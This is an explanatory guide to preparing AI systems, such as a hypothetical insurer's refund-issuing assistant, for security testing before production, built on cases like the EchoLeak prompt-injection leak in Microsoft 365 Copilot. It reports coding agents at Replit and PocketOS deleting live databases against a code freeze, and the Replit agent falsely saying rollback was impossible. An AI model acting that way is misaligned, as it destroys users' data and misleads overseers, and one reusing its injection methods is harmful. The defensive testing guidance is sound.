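# Readiness criteria for security testing of AI systems moving from pilot to production

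## What changes between a pilot and live use, and what a tester needs to know

A pilot is a limited use of a system, with few users, selected data or restricted functions, to learn whether it works. Production is live use, with real users, data and consequences. A security test should come between the two. It is an authorised attempt to find out whether an attacker could make the system leak, alter or do something it should not. Penetration testing and red teaming are forms of security testing. Testers have limited time and cannot try everything, so the value of the test depends heavily on what the organisation can tell them about the system beforehand. A readiness record is the document that contains this information.

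Many organisations are now at this point. The EU's insurance supervisor, EIOPA (2026), surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries and found that nearly two-thirds were already using generative AI, though most of these were still at proof of concept. Customer-facing tools such as chatbots made up 36% of the reported uses, and few of them had moved beyond that stage. The insurers also relied heavily on outside providers.

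In a hypothetical insurer's pilot, an assistant drafts replies for 40 staff from 2,000 copied claim files, and a member of staff reads each draft before sending it. In production, the assistant will serve 300,000 customers from live records and issue refunds of up to £200. It will use a connector to the customer database, an email service and a model hosted by another company.

### The parts of an AI application

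A language model takes in text and predicts what text comes next. The rest of an AI application is ordinary software built around the model. Suppose a customer asks the insurer's assistant why her payout was smaller than her claim. The software builds a prompt that contains the system prompt, which holds the insurer's standing instructions; her message; notes from earlier conversations, if the system has a memory; and passages that a search found in her claim file (engineers call this step retrieval). It sends the prompt to the model, which returns text.

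The text a model produces may be a reply or a request to use a tool, for instance to look up a payment or refund £60. The model cannot move money itself. A separate program reads the request, logs in to the payment system with its own credential, makes the refund and adds the result to the next prompt. The cycle repeats until the model returns a final answer. An AI agent is a system that takes actions through tools in this way. The production assistant is an agent, but the pilot assistant is not, because it only drafts text.

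Software outside the model can apply a limit, called an enforced control, between the model's request and the program's action. A line in the system prompt that forbids refunds above £200 is only an instruction to the model, whereas a payment program that rejects any larger refund enforces the limit whatever the model outputs.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns that each of these components gives an attacker another way in. CREST, a body that accredits penetration testers, also treats the whole system as the thing to test, according to *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms* (Tarre, 2026).

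### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text, placed in a system's input or in material it reads, that the model treats as an instruction. A customer can type it into the chat, or it can arrive indirectly, through a document whose writer never uses the system. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening software to approve it.

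David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, published that post in December 2025 to correct the comparison security specialists often make between prompt injection and SQL injection. In SQL injection, an old attack on databases, the attacker enters a command in a form field. Engineers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which make the database engine treat the field as data no matter what it contains. Language models have no equivalent. The system prompt, the customer's message and the claim file reach the model as one run of text, and nothing inside the model marks some of it as instructions and the rest as information. Developers can lower the odds of a successful attack by training models to favour the operator's instructions or by labelling outside content as data, but David C doubts that anything will bring the odds to zero.

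The damage then depends on what the model's output can trigger. David C's rule of thumb is to imagine giving the attacker direct access to the tools. In the insurer's pilot, a successful injection produces a bad draft that staff can discard. In production, the same injection could cause a refund or a reply containing someone else's claim. More generally, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) argue in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that text that is harmless in a sandboxed chatbot can be dangerous in an agent that can write to a database.

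### What the move to production alters

For the insurer, the hosted model stays the same and nearly everything around it changes.

| | Pilot | Production |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 40 staff | 300,000 customers, any of whom may be hostile |
| Data | 2,000 copied claim files | Live customer records |
| Actions | Drafts text | Replies to customers, issues refunds up to £200 |
| Human check | A member of staff reads every draft | None, unless the insurer adds one |
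| Credentials | None for live systems | Standing credentials for the database, email and refunds |
| Outside components | Hosted model | Hosted model, database connector, email service |

For a tester, who can reach the system in production matters more than how many people use it. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang sort attackers by their access: some can only send prompts, some can send thousands and adjust each one to the last response, and some control a document that the system will later read. During the pilot, only the insurer's employees can send prompts. Documents already pose a risk, since claim files contain letters from claimants, but the pilot uses copies that nobody outside can add to. In production, a claimant can upload a new letter and then ask the assistant about it.

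Standing credentials, which let software log in at any time without a person present, create a different problem. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical support assistant similar to the insurer's. Its owner adds a third-party scheduling component without reviewing its privileges and grants broad access once, at start-up. An attacker takes over the component. The assistant keeps relying on the permission it obtained at start-up, and the attacker moves through it to the agents that handle billing and refunds. This attack could not happen in a pilot that holds no live credentials, so testing that pilot could not reveal it.

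If testers get the assistant to ignore its system prompt during the pilot, the live system very likely has the same weakness, because it uses the same model and prompt. A pilot test that finds no weaknesses is much less reliable evidence about the live system.

In *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, Bousetouane (2026) tested agents over 10,000 turns of adversarial conversation in healthcare and finance settings. Half the turns used weak instructions, loosely specified tools and few guardrails, and the other half used improved versions of all three. For the most capable of the three models tested, the improvements reduced the share of turns that ended in a defect from 48.98% to 0.84%. The tests were deliberately hostile, so these figures are not forecasts of live failure rates. Bousetouane also changed several things at once, so the separate effect of each is unclear, and he is affiliated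 with the company that makes the testing software. Even so, such a wide gap makes it hard to treat a test result as a fact about the model alone.

Assumptions made for a pilot sometimes carry over into production unnoticed. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) report on two commercial agent products that their team at IBM Research tested in 2025. One was a playground for building agents, whose developers had imposed few restrictions because they assumed users would add safeguards before going live. But users could publish an agent from the playground straight to a public address. The testers found they could run commands on the machines behind it, nothing limited outgoing connections, and data left over from one session could be accessible to the next user.

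### How the testing differs

An ordinary penetration test relies on repeatability, since a tester who finds a flaw can reproduce it with the same input. *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit*, by the security-testing firm NVISO, contrasts a discount calculator, which has one right answer, with a request to summarise meeting notes, which has thousands of acceptable ones. With no single expected result to compare against, testers have to check that the summary stays within stated bounds, and repeat the check many times because the next run may differ. Fixing the model's random settings makes runs more alike, but it does not stop an attacker from finding new wording. NVISO describes a chatbot with a single rule, never to reveal its system prompt. The team had tested it against known tricks, but two days after launch a user got round the rule with a variation that the test suite did not include.

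A pilot with no improper disclosures is weak evidence that live use will have none. Suppose that one in 10,000 of the insurer's replies discloses something it should not, independently of the rest. A pilot that produced one draft for each of its 2,000 files would have about an 82% chance of showing no such reply. If each of the 300,000 customers then wrote in once, the insurer should expect around 30 such replies. This estimate is optimistic because it treats failures as accidents, whereas an attacker looks for wording that works and reuses it.

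*AI security testing*, from the OWASP AI Exchange, a community project on software security, lists what makes agents harder to test, including chains of steps that vary between runs, tools chosen along the way, and stored state that outlasts a conversation. Much of the system can still be tested conventionally, because log-ins, rate limits and input checks behave the same every time. If the payment program enforces the £200 ceiling, the tester can request £201 and check that it is refused. If the ceiling exists only as a sentence in the system prompt, the tester has to estimate how often it fails, and would need about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in a hundred.

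The other difference is ownership. With a hosted model, the insurer, as the customer, cannot inspect the weights or the training, so the tester can examine only what the provider's interface exposes, as Devansh notes in a practitioner's blog post, *AI pentest scoping playbook*. The provider secures its own network and endpoints, but the customer must still protect its access keys, control how the application handles the model's output, and keep logs, according to *Considerations When Including AI Implementations in Penetration Testing* (2024), from the assessment firm Schellman.

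### What the tester needs to know

Devansh lists more than eighty questions for an organisation to answer before it scopes a test, and argues that anyone who cannot answer them does not understand the system well enough to have it tested. This is a demanding standard, and he gives no evidence on which questions matter most. Four criteria and a condition on where the test takes place cover most of what determines whether a test's results are meaningful.

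Data access is everything the system can read under each identity it uses, intended or not. The insurer may intend the assistant to see one customer's claim at a time, but the tester needs to know what the connector's database account can open, which could be every file. Permitted actions are the things the system may do to other systems, such as send messages, write or delete data, or make payments. The £200 ceiling limits each refund but not the total, so five hundred refunds at the ceiling would come to £100,000.

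A behavioural boundary is a written, testable statement of what the system must not say or do, even under attack. For example, a tester can try to break "The assistant never discloses one customer's claim to another", but "The assistant should handle customer data responsibly" is too vague to test. A third-party dependency is a component that the organisation relies on but does not control. For the insurer, these include at least the hosted model and the email service, and also the connector if a supplier runs it.

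Security testing needs a test copy of the live system that matches it where it matters and cannot affect real customers. Refunds would go untested if the copy lacked the refund tool, and a copy still connected to the live email service could email real policyholders.

Most of this lies outside the model by design. Zhang and Nian (2026), in *Agent Audit*, attribute many agent security failures to the surrounding software: tool code that passes untrusted input to dangerous operations, exposed credentials, and connectors with too many privileges. Their scanner found 40 of the 42 such faults they had marked in 22 samples, which shows that tools can detect these faults but not how common they are in live systems. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), which draws on interviews with 20 deployment teams and a survey of 306 practitioners, concludes that teams get reliability from the design of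 the whole system rather than from better algorithms. If the safeguards are in the surrounding system, a tester who knows only which model the insurer uses knows little about them.

The reason to give testers the readiness record, even though real attackers don't get one and a test without it might be more realistic, is that it saves time. A tester on a fixed contract could otherwise spend the first week working out which tools exist, while an attacker can take as long as needed. Eykholt and colleagues tested two products. For one, an assistant that fixes software bugs, they had the source code, an infrastructure diagram and an isolated copy to attack. They say that they did not strictly need this inside information and that a determined attacker could have inferred much of it, but that it sped up the work. Neither engagement was compared with an uninformed test, so the two don't show that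 informed testers find more.

In the same engagement, the developers told the testers that a user who tagged an issue for the assistant was "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent", which set no limit on what the assistant was allowed to do. They had also assumed that their cloud infrastructure was safe enough because it had hosted other applications, but none of those applications wrote and ran commands in response to text from strangers. If the developers had written down either belief before the test, somebody could have questioned it.

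### Ready to test, ready to release

Completing the record makes a system ready for a test, but still far from ready for customers. Bousetouane's paper is about the decision to release a system, and he is clear that testing does not settle that decision. A red-team report can expose unsafe behaviour, but somebody must still judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, whether fixes exist, and whether the organisation can monitor the system and withdraw it.

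He turns this into an index. Each system gets four scores from 0 to 100, for its behaviour under test, the quality of its instructions and tools, its compliance evidence, and its governance, meaning who owns it, who approved it and how they would roll it back. The index is the geometric mean of the four, so one bad score drags it down. His weakest finance configuration scored 2, 28, 55 and 50, which average 33.75 but have a geometric mean of 19.81. Some defects, such as a breach of tool limits, also cap the index below the threshold for release.

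The evidence for the index is weaker than the idea behind it. Bousetouane tested 12 configurations, of which 8 failed a separate set of traps. He reports that the index ranked failures below passes almost perfectly (0.98, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), against 0.80 for the behaviour score alone. His table of scores does not support the lower figure. Every configuration that passed scored 96 or more on behaviour and every one that failed scored below 53, so behaviour alone would have ranked them perfectly. The idea still holds, because a behaviour score does not measure who is watching the system or who can switch it off.

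In Bousetouane's index, missing evidence blocks release until someone supplies it. A record of readiness for testing needs the same rule, because a blank line could mean either "the assistant has no access to medical reports" or "nobody has checked". The insurer can be ready for a test and then fail it badly, which would be a useful outcome. But it cannot sensibly release the assistant based on a test whose record was wrong, because the testers would have attacked a system that differs from the one customers will use.

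Even if testing found no problems, whoever signs the release would still have to consider whether the assistant's tasks suit agentic AI. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and an assistant that reads live claim records and pays out money is hard to reconcile with that advice.

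## Data access: the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. It can summarise an employee's recent emails or find information about a project, using the emails and files that the employee has permission to open. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal some of that material by sending the employee one email. The outsider needed no account, and the employee did not have to click on anything. The employee only had to use Copilot later for ordinary work, when it might read the outsider's email along with the employee's other emails and files.

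The researchers named the flaw EchoLeak and reported it privately to Microsoft. According to Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* (2025), Microsoft made the first repairs in April and completed the fix in May. Microsoft made the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. It published an advisory for the flaw, CVE-2025-32711, on 11 June.

Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 (critical) on the industry's standard severity scale. The US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (high), according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Neither score reflects how much data a particular company let Copilot read, which largely determined how much the company could have lost.

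No customer is known to have lost data. Microsoft's advisory, reproduced in the vulnerability database exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), marks the flaw as not exploited. Aim Labs, which found the flaw, reports in *EchoLeak* that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. Both claims depend on Microsoft's own account, since it runs the service. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection extracting data from a production AI system, but the extraction they describe was a demonstration by researchers.

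Copilot's default settings left organisations exposed, so Aim Labs thinks it very likely that most customers were at risk. For about four months after the report, customers had no public warning of the flaw and could not have repaired it themselves. They could, however, limit what Copilot read, because Microsoft already let them exclude emails from outside the organisation or block files and emails with certain labels.

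### Three properties

EchoLeak was possible because Copilot had what the software developer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". According to his *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, a system is in danger whenever it has access to private data, reads content that an attacker can supply, and has some way for data to get out. Each of the three was a normal part of Copilot, and a reviewer who looked at them one at a time could reasonably have approved them all.

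Microsoft had also installed filters to catch injected instructions and remove outside links from Copilot's answers, but the researchers got past them. Such defences only reduce the chance of a successful attack, as David C argues, so it makes sense to examine the three properties before the filters.

The same pattern has recurred in Copilot. In June 2026 Microsoft disclosed another flaw that could leak data after one click by the victim. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) lists it as critical, already fixed and not exploited. In December 2026 the EchoLeak team, now at Cato Networks, published three more flaws that required no click. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Microsoft had patched all three between September and November, and that Cato knew of no affected customers.

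Each of the three newer flaws let data leave the system by a different route. One route went through a component that Microsoft had designed to have no outside network connection. An organisation that relies on a design document to list these routes may therefore miss some, so testers should try the routes the design rules out as well as those it allows.

### What to write down before the test

A readiness record would have shown testers that Copilot combined the three properties and where to look. It would not have revealed EchoLeak itself, which took specialists to find. The record needs four entries.

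The first is every source the system can read, and the identity it uses to read each one. Copilot uses the identity of the person asking, whereas the insurer's connector uses its own database account. An entry that just says "customer database" does not show this difference. The entry should also note how sensitive each source is, which the European standard ETSI EN 304 223 covers in its own provision.

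The next question is which sources outsiders can write to. Where a source is stored is a poor guide to this. The insurer's claim files are in an internal database, but claimants, repair garages and solicitors all write to them. Anyone who knows an internal mailbox's address can write to it.

The record also needs to list every channel through which output leaves the system. These include the visible reply, emails the system sends, files it creates, links it displays, text it passes to other programs, and requests that the surrounding software makes in the background. The prompt also leaves the organisation whenever another company hosts the model.

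Finally, the record should state whether the software checks the user's permissions before documents reach the model. In a sound design for the insurer, the connector takes the customer's number from her login and adds it to every database query, so the search can return only her records. In a weaker design, the model writes a customer number into its request and the connector looks up whatever number it receives. The two designs behave the same until someone gets the model to write a different number. In the weakest design, the connector searches every file and the system prompt instructs the model to mention only the right customer's files.

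A permission check would not have stopped EchoLeak. Copilot read only what the employee was entitled to read, and the leak would have sent it to someone who wasn't. The check would still help the insurer a lot, because most attackers will be customers typing into the chat. If the connector returns only a customer's own records, a successful injection can extract only that customer's own claim data.

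Documents written by third parties remain a risk. Suppose a garage's letter in a customer's claim file contains an injection. The assistant, which has access to the customer's records, reads the letter while answering her and is then in the same position as Copilot. At that point, limiting where the assistant can send data stops the leak. For example, the insurer could have the email program reject any address other than the one on the customer's account.

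### Why a refusal proves little

Suppose a tester logs in as one test customer and asks for another's claim, and the assistant replies that it cannot share other customers' information. The connector may have returned nothing, or it may have returned the claim and the model left it out of its reply. In the second case, the other customer's data is already in the prompt, and a differently worded request may get the model to reveal it. Aim Labs counted everything in the model's context as data that EchoLeak could have leaked, including the chat history and any files that Copilot had fetched.

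The reply looks the same either way, so the tester needs to see either what the connector returned or the full prompt sent to the model. The insurer has to turn on logging of this data in the test copy and give the tester access to the logs. With a product such as Copilot, where the vendor runs the retrieval, the customer may not be able to see the full prompt, and the record should note this.

An empty log doesn't prove that the access check worked. Search software returns only the best matches, so another customer's claim may have been open to the query but ranked too low to appear. To rule this out, the tester can plant an invented claim containing an unusual phrase, then ask about the phrase as the claim's owner and again as another customer. If the claim reaches the prompt only for the owner, the check worked for that request. The tester would then repeat the comparison for each source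 and each way of asking, since a check on the claims search may not cover the payment lookup, for example.

### Over-shared files

Copilot's permission check usually works, but the permissions themselves can be too broad. In *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, John (2026) reports that Copilot shows employees only what they already have permission to see, but security experts are concerned that this includes a great deal. The TikTok was a sketch in which an employee asks Copilot for help with her performance goals and learns from a restructuring document that she is about to lose her job.

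Minasyan (2025), writing for Microsoft in *Mitigate Oversharing to Govern Microsoft 365 Copilot and Agents*, attributes most over-sharing to configuration rather than malice. A site's privacy setting may give the whole organisation access, or new sharing links may default to "everyone". Sometimes a folder's permissions no longer match those of its parent site.

Many of these mistakes are years old and did little harm, because an employee had to know that a file existed before looking for it. Michael Bargury, co-founder of the AI security firm Zenity, argues in People Matters' *Microsoft Copilot could expose confidential layoff plans to employees* that companies' permission systems relied on this difficulty to deter curious people, but "agents don't get frustrated or tired."

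A small pilot tends to hide the problem. If a company has 5,000 internal sites, and 50 of them hold a sensitive file that every employee can open, a pilot covering 100 sites at random would include one of the 50 on average. If the company chose the 100 sites because they seemed low-risk, the pilot could easily include none, and the wide launch would expose all 50 at once. A few dozen pilot users will also ask fewer questions than the whole workforce, and they may have access to much the same files as one another.

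The insurer's pilot could similarly run for a year without anyone noticing that it lacked a permission check, because its staff handle claims and are allowed to read any of the copied files. If the assistant put one claimant's details into a draft for another, the staff member reading it would see a mistake, but nothing they were not entitled to see. Customers are each allowed to see only their own file, so the check first matters at launch.

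### Microsoft's guidance on over-sharing

Microsoft divides a Copilot roll-out into an optional pilot phase, a deploy phase and an operate phase. In the pilot, according to Minasyan, a subset of users gets Copilot with access to up to 100 popular, low-risk sites. Microsoft advises customers on one of its standard licences to allow two to four days for this phase and to start from a list of their 100 most visited sites. In the deploy phase, the customer extends Copilot to the whole organisation while fixing over-sharing, tightening site privacy and enforcing labels. The operate phase consists of ongoing monitoring and automated policies.

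This is sensible advice for limiting harm during a pilot, but it makes the pilot weak evidence about what happens after it. Minasyan says the pilot helps reveal over-sharing. It can do so for the sites it covers, but popular sites have many readers who might notice a problem, and the worst cases may well be in sites that nobody has visited for years. Microsoft's default weekly risk assessment has the same bias because it covers the 100 most active sites. Administrators can run custom assessments of other sites, and another Microsoft tool finds sites that are inactive or have no owner. A company preparing for a security test should use both before it relies on the pilot.

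If a company cleans up permissions while it rolls out Copilot, some employees will have Copilot before the clean-up reaches the files they can open, and a test before the roll-out will examine permissions that are about to change. It would be better to finish the clean-up for the most sensitive material first, and to use Microsoft's setting that blocks Copilot from whole sites for the rest. Minasyan suggests that setting as a temporary measure while administrators repair the underlying permissions.

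Microsoft also offers a policy to stop Copilot from processing files and emails with chosen sensitivity labels. Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes a coding error that let Copilot Chat use confidential emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite this policy. Customers reported the error on 21 January 2026, Microsoft issued its notice on 3 February, and a fix followed that month, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*. Inboxes were unaffected, so a tester who placed a labelled email in an inbox and asked Copilot about it would have concluded that the policy worked. The test has to cover every location where the policy should apply, and testers should record an administrator's statement that the policy is on as a claim to verify.

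Bargury doubts that restricting files can be enough. He compares keeping sensitive data from agents to a game of Whac-a-Mole, and recommends assuming that they will find it, then detecting and responding quickly. His company sells agent security, so he has a commercial interest in this advice, but he is probably right that a large organisation will never correct every permission. Detection helps less when the reader is a customer, because she will have read somebody else's claim before an alert sounds. The insurer's data is also easier to restrict than a company's entire file store, since the assistant needs only a few tables in one database.

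*Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* (Palmer, 2026) reports a survey by CoreView, which sells tools for managing Microsoft 365. The survey found that two-thirds of organisations had delayed or cancelled Copilot deployment over fears about confidential data. Delaying deployment does not by itself correct any permissions.

### Synthetic, masked or live data

The test copy of the assistant needs records to read. The insurer can invent them, disguise real ones or use live ones, and each choice limits what the test can find.

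Synthetic records are the safest, since a successful attack on them harms nobody. The insurer can also put a unique marker in each one, so that if a marker turns up in the wrong customer's chat, the tester knows there is a leak and where it came from. But synthetic data contains only the problems its author thought of. It won't include a medical report filed under the wrong claim, or a folder that a former employee opened to everyone in 2019, so a test on it can show that a permission check fails but not that the live permissions are right.

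Masked data consists of real records with the identifying details replaced. It keeps much of the disorder of real files, including long letters, odd formats and notes in the wrong field. Replacing names and policy numbers in database fields is easy, but letters are harder, because a description of a rare illness in a small village can identify someone without naming them. Masking can also distort the test. If it changes the format of policy numbers, a filter that looks for them in outgoing replies may miss them in the test and catch them in production. And when a team copies records into a test database, it often doesn't copy the original access rights, so testers can't see over-sharing.

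Only live data has the real permissions. But a successful attack on live data discloses a real person's claim to the tester and the company that hosts the model, and records it in the logs, so the test could itself become a data breach.

The insurer can use both kinds of data. It can attack the assistant using synthetic records, and separately list which live records the connector's account can open, which doesn't require anyone to read their contents. Microsoft provides reports of this kind for SharePoint, its file-sharing system, showing how many people can open each site. A small masked sample can then show how the assistant handles real letters. The insurer should record which data it used, because "the testers found no leaks" means something different for invented claims than for real ones. Suitable data can also be hard to get, as testers in Singapore's assurance pilot found.

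### The insurer's data table

For the insurer's assistant, the data entries in the readiness record might look like this.

| Source | Identity that reads it | Who can write to it | Exit channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | The customer's login | Any customer | Chat reply |
| Customer and payment records | The connector's database account, which can open the records of all 300,000 customers | Staff; customers, for their contact details | Chat reply, email |
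| Claim files and attached letters | The same database account | Staff, claimants, garages, solicitors | Chat reply, email |
| Fraud investigators' notes | The same database account, although the assistant has no use for them | Staff | None intended |
| Notes from earlier conversations | None; the insurer has switched this feature off | Nobody | None |

The last row is there so that a tester can tell "switched off" from "nobody checked".

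The exit column lists only the channels the insurer intends, but the model can put any passage from its prompt into anything it writes. Besides replies and emails, the assistant writes a short reference on each refund, which appears on the recipient's bank statement. The tester therefore has nine combinations to try, pairing each of three kinds of private data (customer records, claim files and fraud notes) with each of the three channels. All data that reaches the prompt also goes to the company that hosts the model, and the insurer has to settle that by contract because a test can't.

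The insurer can cut off the assistant's access to the fraud notes before it pays for a test. Nobody meant the assistant to read them, and it can only because they share a database with the claim files. Giving the connector a new account that can't open the notes removes one source and three of the nine combinations.

The insurer then adds a line on the permission check: "The connector takes the customer number from the login and adds it to every query." The only evidence so far, recorded beside it, is the developer's word. The tester should test this line first, because if it is wrong, any customer who finds the right wording could read any other customer's claim.

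## Permitted actions: the Replit agent that deleted a live database

Replit is a platform where an AI agent builds apps that users describe in ordinary language. The agent writes code and runs commands, so it can create, change or empty a database. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was using Replit to build an app for members of SaaStr, the community he founded for people who run software companies.

SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* gives Lemkin's account. After nine days and more than 100 hours of work, he had declared a code freeze and told the agent eleven times in capital letters not to change anything. The agent also had orders to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", according to SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025). When some database queries came back empty,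 it ran commands that deleted the live database.

The database held records on 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies, and Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) gives almost the same figures. The agent then told Lemkin that he could not roll back because it had destroyed every version of the database. This was false, and Lemkin recovered the data. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* points out that Replit's public documentation described a rollback that covered database changes, but the agent had no access to it.

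Lemkin posted screenshots in which the agent explained that it had "panicked". A model generates such an explanation the same way it generates any other text, so it is poor evidence of what went wrong. The app's set-up is better evidence, because it had a single database for both development and live data, and the agent had full access to it while building. Lemkin writes that it never occurred to him that development and live data shared a database.

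Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on 20 July that an agent in development had deleted production data. NDTV reports that he called this "unacceptable" and promised a refund and a post-mortem. Replit began giving apps separate development and production databases, which Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* described as still in beta. According to SaaStr, Replit also added a one-click restore, gave the agent access to the rollback documentation, and planned a mode in which the agent can discuss changes but not make them. In October, Replit (2025) started keeping deleted databases for seven days. Lemkin welcomed the changes but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze.

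### A loss with no attacker

Nobody attacked Replit or Lemkin. The agent had permission to delete the records, and it used that permission at the wrong moment.

Accidents matter to security testing because an attacker who injects instructions into an agent's prompt can try to make it do anything it could do by mistake. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang define a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit or accidentally trigger, which covers both cases. Testers who start from a list of what the system can do know the worst outcomes before they try anything, and can work back to what could cause them. They would not get this from a list of known attacks, which they can use to find out which of those attacks work today.

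PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use for reservations and payments, lost its production database in a similar incident in April 2026 (on the 24th, according to the AI Incident Database). Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database and its backups with one call to Railway, the company that hosted them.

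Abdelwahab gives Railway's explanation in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. While trying to fix an unrelated problem, it found a Railway token, a credential that software uses, on the developer's machine. Railway offers tokens limited to one project or one environment within it, but this one covered the whole account. Abdelwahab admits that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the choice between these types obvious.

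Anyone who deleted a database volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it. The agent used the programming interface (API), where deletion was immediate and also removed the backups from view, so they appeared to be lost. Railway knew about the difference. After a customer lost a volume on 13 April, an employee explained in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions made through the website.

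Railway recovered all of PocketOS's data. It then extended the 48-hour delay to the API, so one call by "a runaway script or an overeager agent" can no longer wipe out data (Railway, *Undoable volume deletes*, 2026).

Lemkin's agent used access that Replit had given it, whereas the PocketOS agent used a credential that nobody had meant it to have. A list of the PocketOS agent's intended tools would have missed the call that did the damage. Abdelwahab recommends Railway's own connector for agents and writes that its fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue, but those tools limit only an agent that has no other means of access. If an agent can run commands on a machine, its inventory has to include every credential stored there.

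### What the inventory should record

A tester needs an entry for every call the system can make, not just every tool. A payment tool may be able to look up, issue and cancel refunds, and these actions carry different risks. If two routes lead to the same action, each needs its own entry because their limits may differ, as they did at Railway.

Each entry should name the identity (the account or credential) that makes the call and list everything else that identity could do. It should then put the call into one of three classes.

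- **Read.** The call changes nothing, although it can still expose data.
- **Reversible change.** Somebody can undo the call before it does lasting harm.
- **Irreversible change.** Nobody can reliably undo the call. Emails and payments usually belong here.

The middle class of actions is the easiest to get wrong, because reversing a setting does not undo what happened while it was in effect. An administrator can reverse a password reset in a minute, but that does not help if a stranger has already used the reset to get into the account and read its contents.

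The entry should also state the limit on the call and whether it is an enforced control or only an instruction. If nothing would stop the forbidden action once the model requested it, the limit is only an instruction. Lemkin's eleven warnings were all instructions. Replit could have enforced the freeze by switching the agent to a read-only database account, so that the database refused any deletion, but Lemkin says Replit's architecture made a true freeze impossible at the time.

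The record should also name the role that approves the call and describe what that person sees before deciding. If the model writes the summary on the approval screen, an injection can alter both the summary and the request. For a refund, the screen should take the amount and recipient directly from the payment program.

The last item is whether anyone has tested the rollback, and when. Lemkin and Crane both found out whether they could recover their data only after they had lost it. A rollback may also restore less than people assume. Restoring a Replit project to an earlier checkpoint leaves the database unchanged by default and never restores the production database automatically, according to a Replit help page. Replit's *Data recovery* describes a separate procedure for production, which goes back seven days on one of the standard plans. Someone who had practised only the first procedure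 would discover the gap during an emergency. A person should run the test and inspect the restored data, since the agent's statements about recovery were wrong in Lemkin's case.

### Separate databases and separate credentials

Replit's *Development and production* explains how the separation now works. An app finds its database through a setting called DATABASE_URL, which points to the development database in the editor, where the agent works, and to the production database in the published app. The same code runs in both places, but a deletion in the editor affects only development data.

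Separate databases help much less if one credential gives access to both. Railway already let customers keep production apart from staging, the rehearsal copy of a system, but an account-wide token works on every project. The pilot and the live system therefore need separate keys and accounts as well as separate databases, and no live key should be on a machine that the pilot can read. With permission, a tester can check the separation by trying each pilot credential on production and each production credential on the pilot, and every attempt should fail.

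Copied data can also introduce a weakness into production. Replit warns customers to copy development data into production only if it is safe to use there, because it can include test accounts. A test account whose password the whole team knows would be an easy way into the live system.

The insurer's pilot was well separated from live data because it used copied files and held no live credentials. The production assistant can't be separated in this way because it has to read live records and pay real refunds, so it needs limits on each action.

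### Singapore's framework and the OWASP list

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, sets out how organisations that deploy agents can choose such limits. It separates an agent's action-space, meaning what its tools and permissions let it do, from its autonomy, meaning how far it decides for itself. Lemkin tried to reduce the agent's autonomy through instructions but left its action-space unchanged.

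The framework recommends that organisations set limits at the planning stage and prefer fixed rules to prompts. An organisation should make a tool impossible to call, or restrict it to reading, instead of instructing an agent not to use it. Each agent should have its own identity, tied to a responsible person or department, with permissions that expire and never exceed those of the person who granted them. The framework lists permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments as irreversible actions that may need human approval. If the approval system fails, the action should be refused by default.

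The framework also advises organisations to test, before deployment, whether the agent calls the right tools with the right permissions and asks for human approval when it should. IMDA's worked example, on an open-source assistant called OpenClaw, recommends attempting forbidden actions to confirm that the restrictions hold. The framework then advises a gradual roll-out with monitoring, because no test can anticipate everything an agent may do.

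In December, OWASP (2025) published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a list of risks. The second entry, tool misuse, covers agents that use legitimate tools in harmful ways. Either an ambiguous prompt or an injection can cause this, according to Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here*, so the category fits the Replit case. The third, identity and privilege abuse, fits PocketOS. The list's general principle is "least agency", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* defines as giving agents only the minimum autonomy needed for safe, bounded tasks. A list organised by risk can help an insurer check that its inventory is complete, but it is less useful for deciding when a pilot is ready to go live.

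### Whether tight limits remove the benefit

An agent that has to ask permission for everything saves little work. In the insurer's pilot, a member of staff reads every draft, and the insurer is moving to production to end that review. IMDA says that continuous human oversight of every agent is impractical at scale, and proposes varying the limits with the risk.

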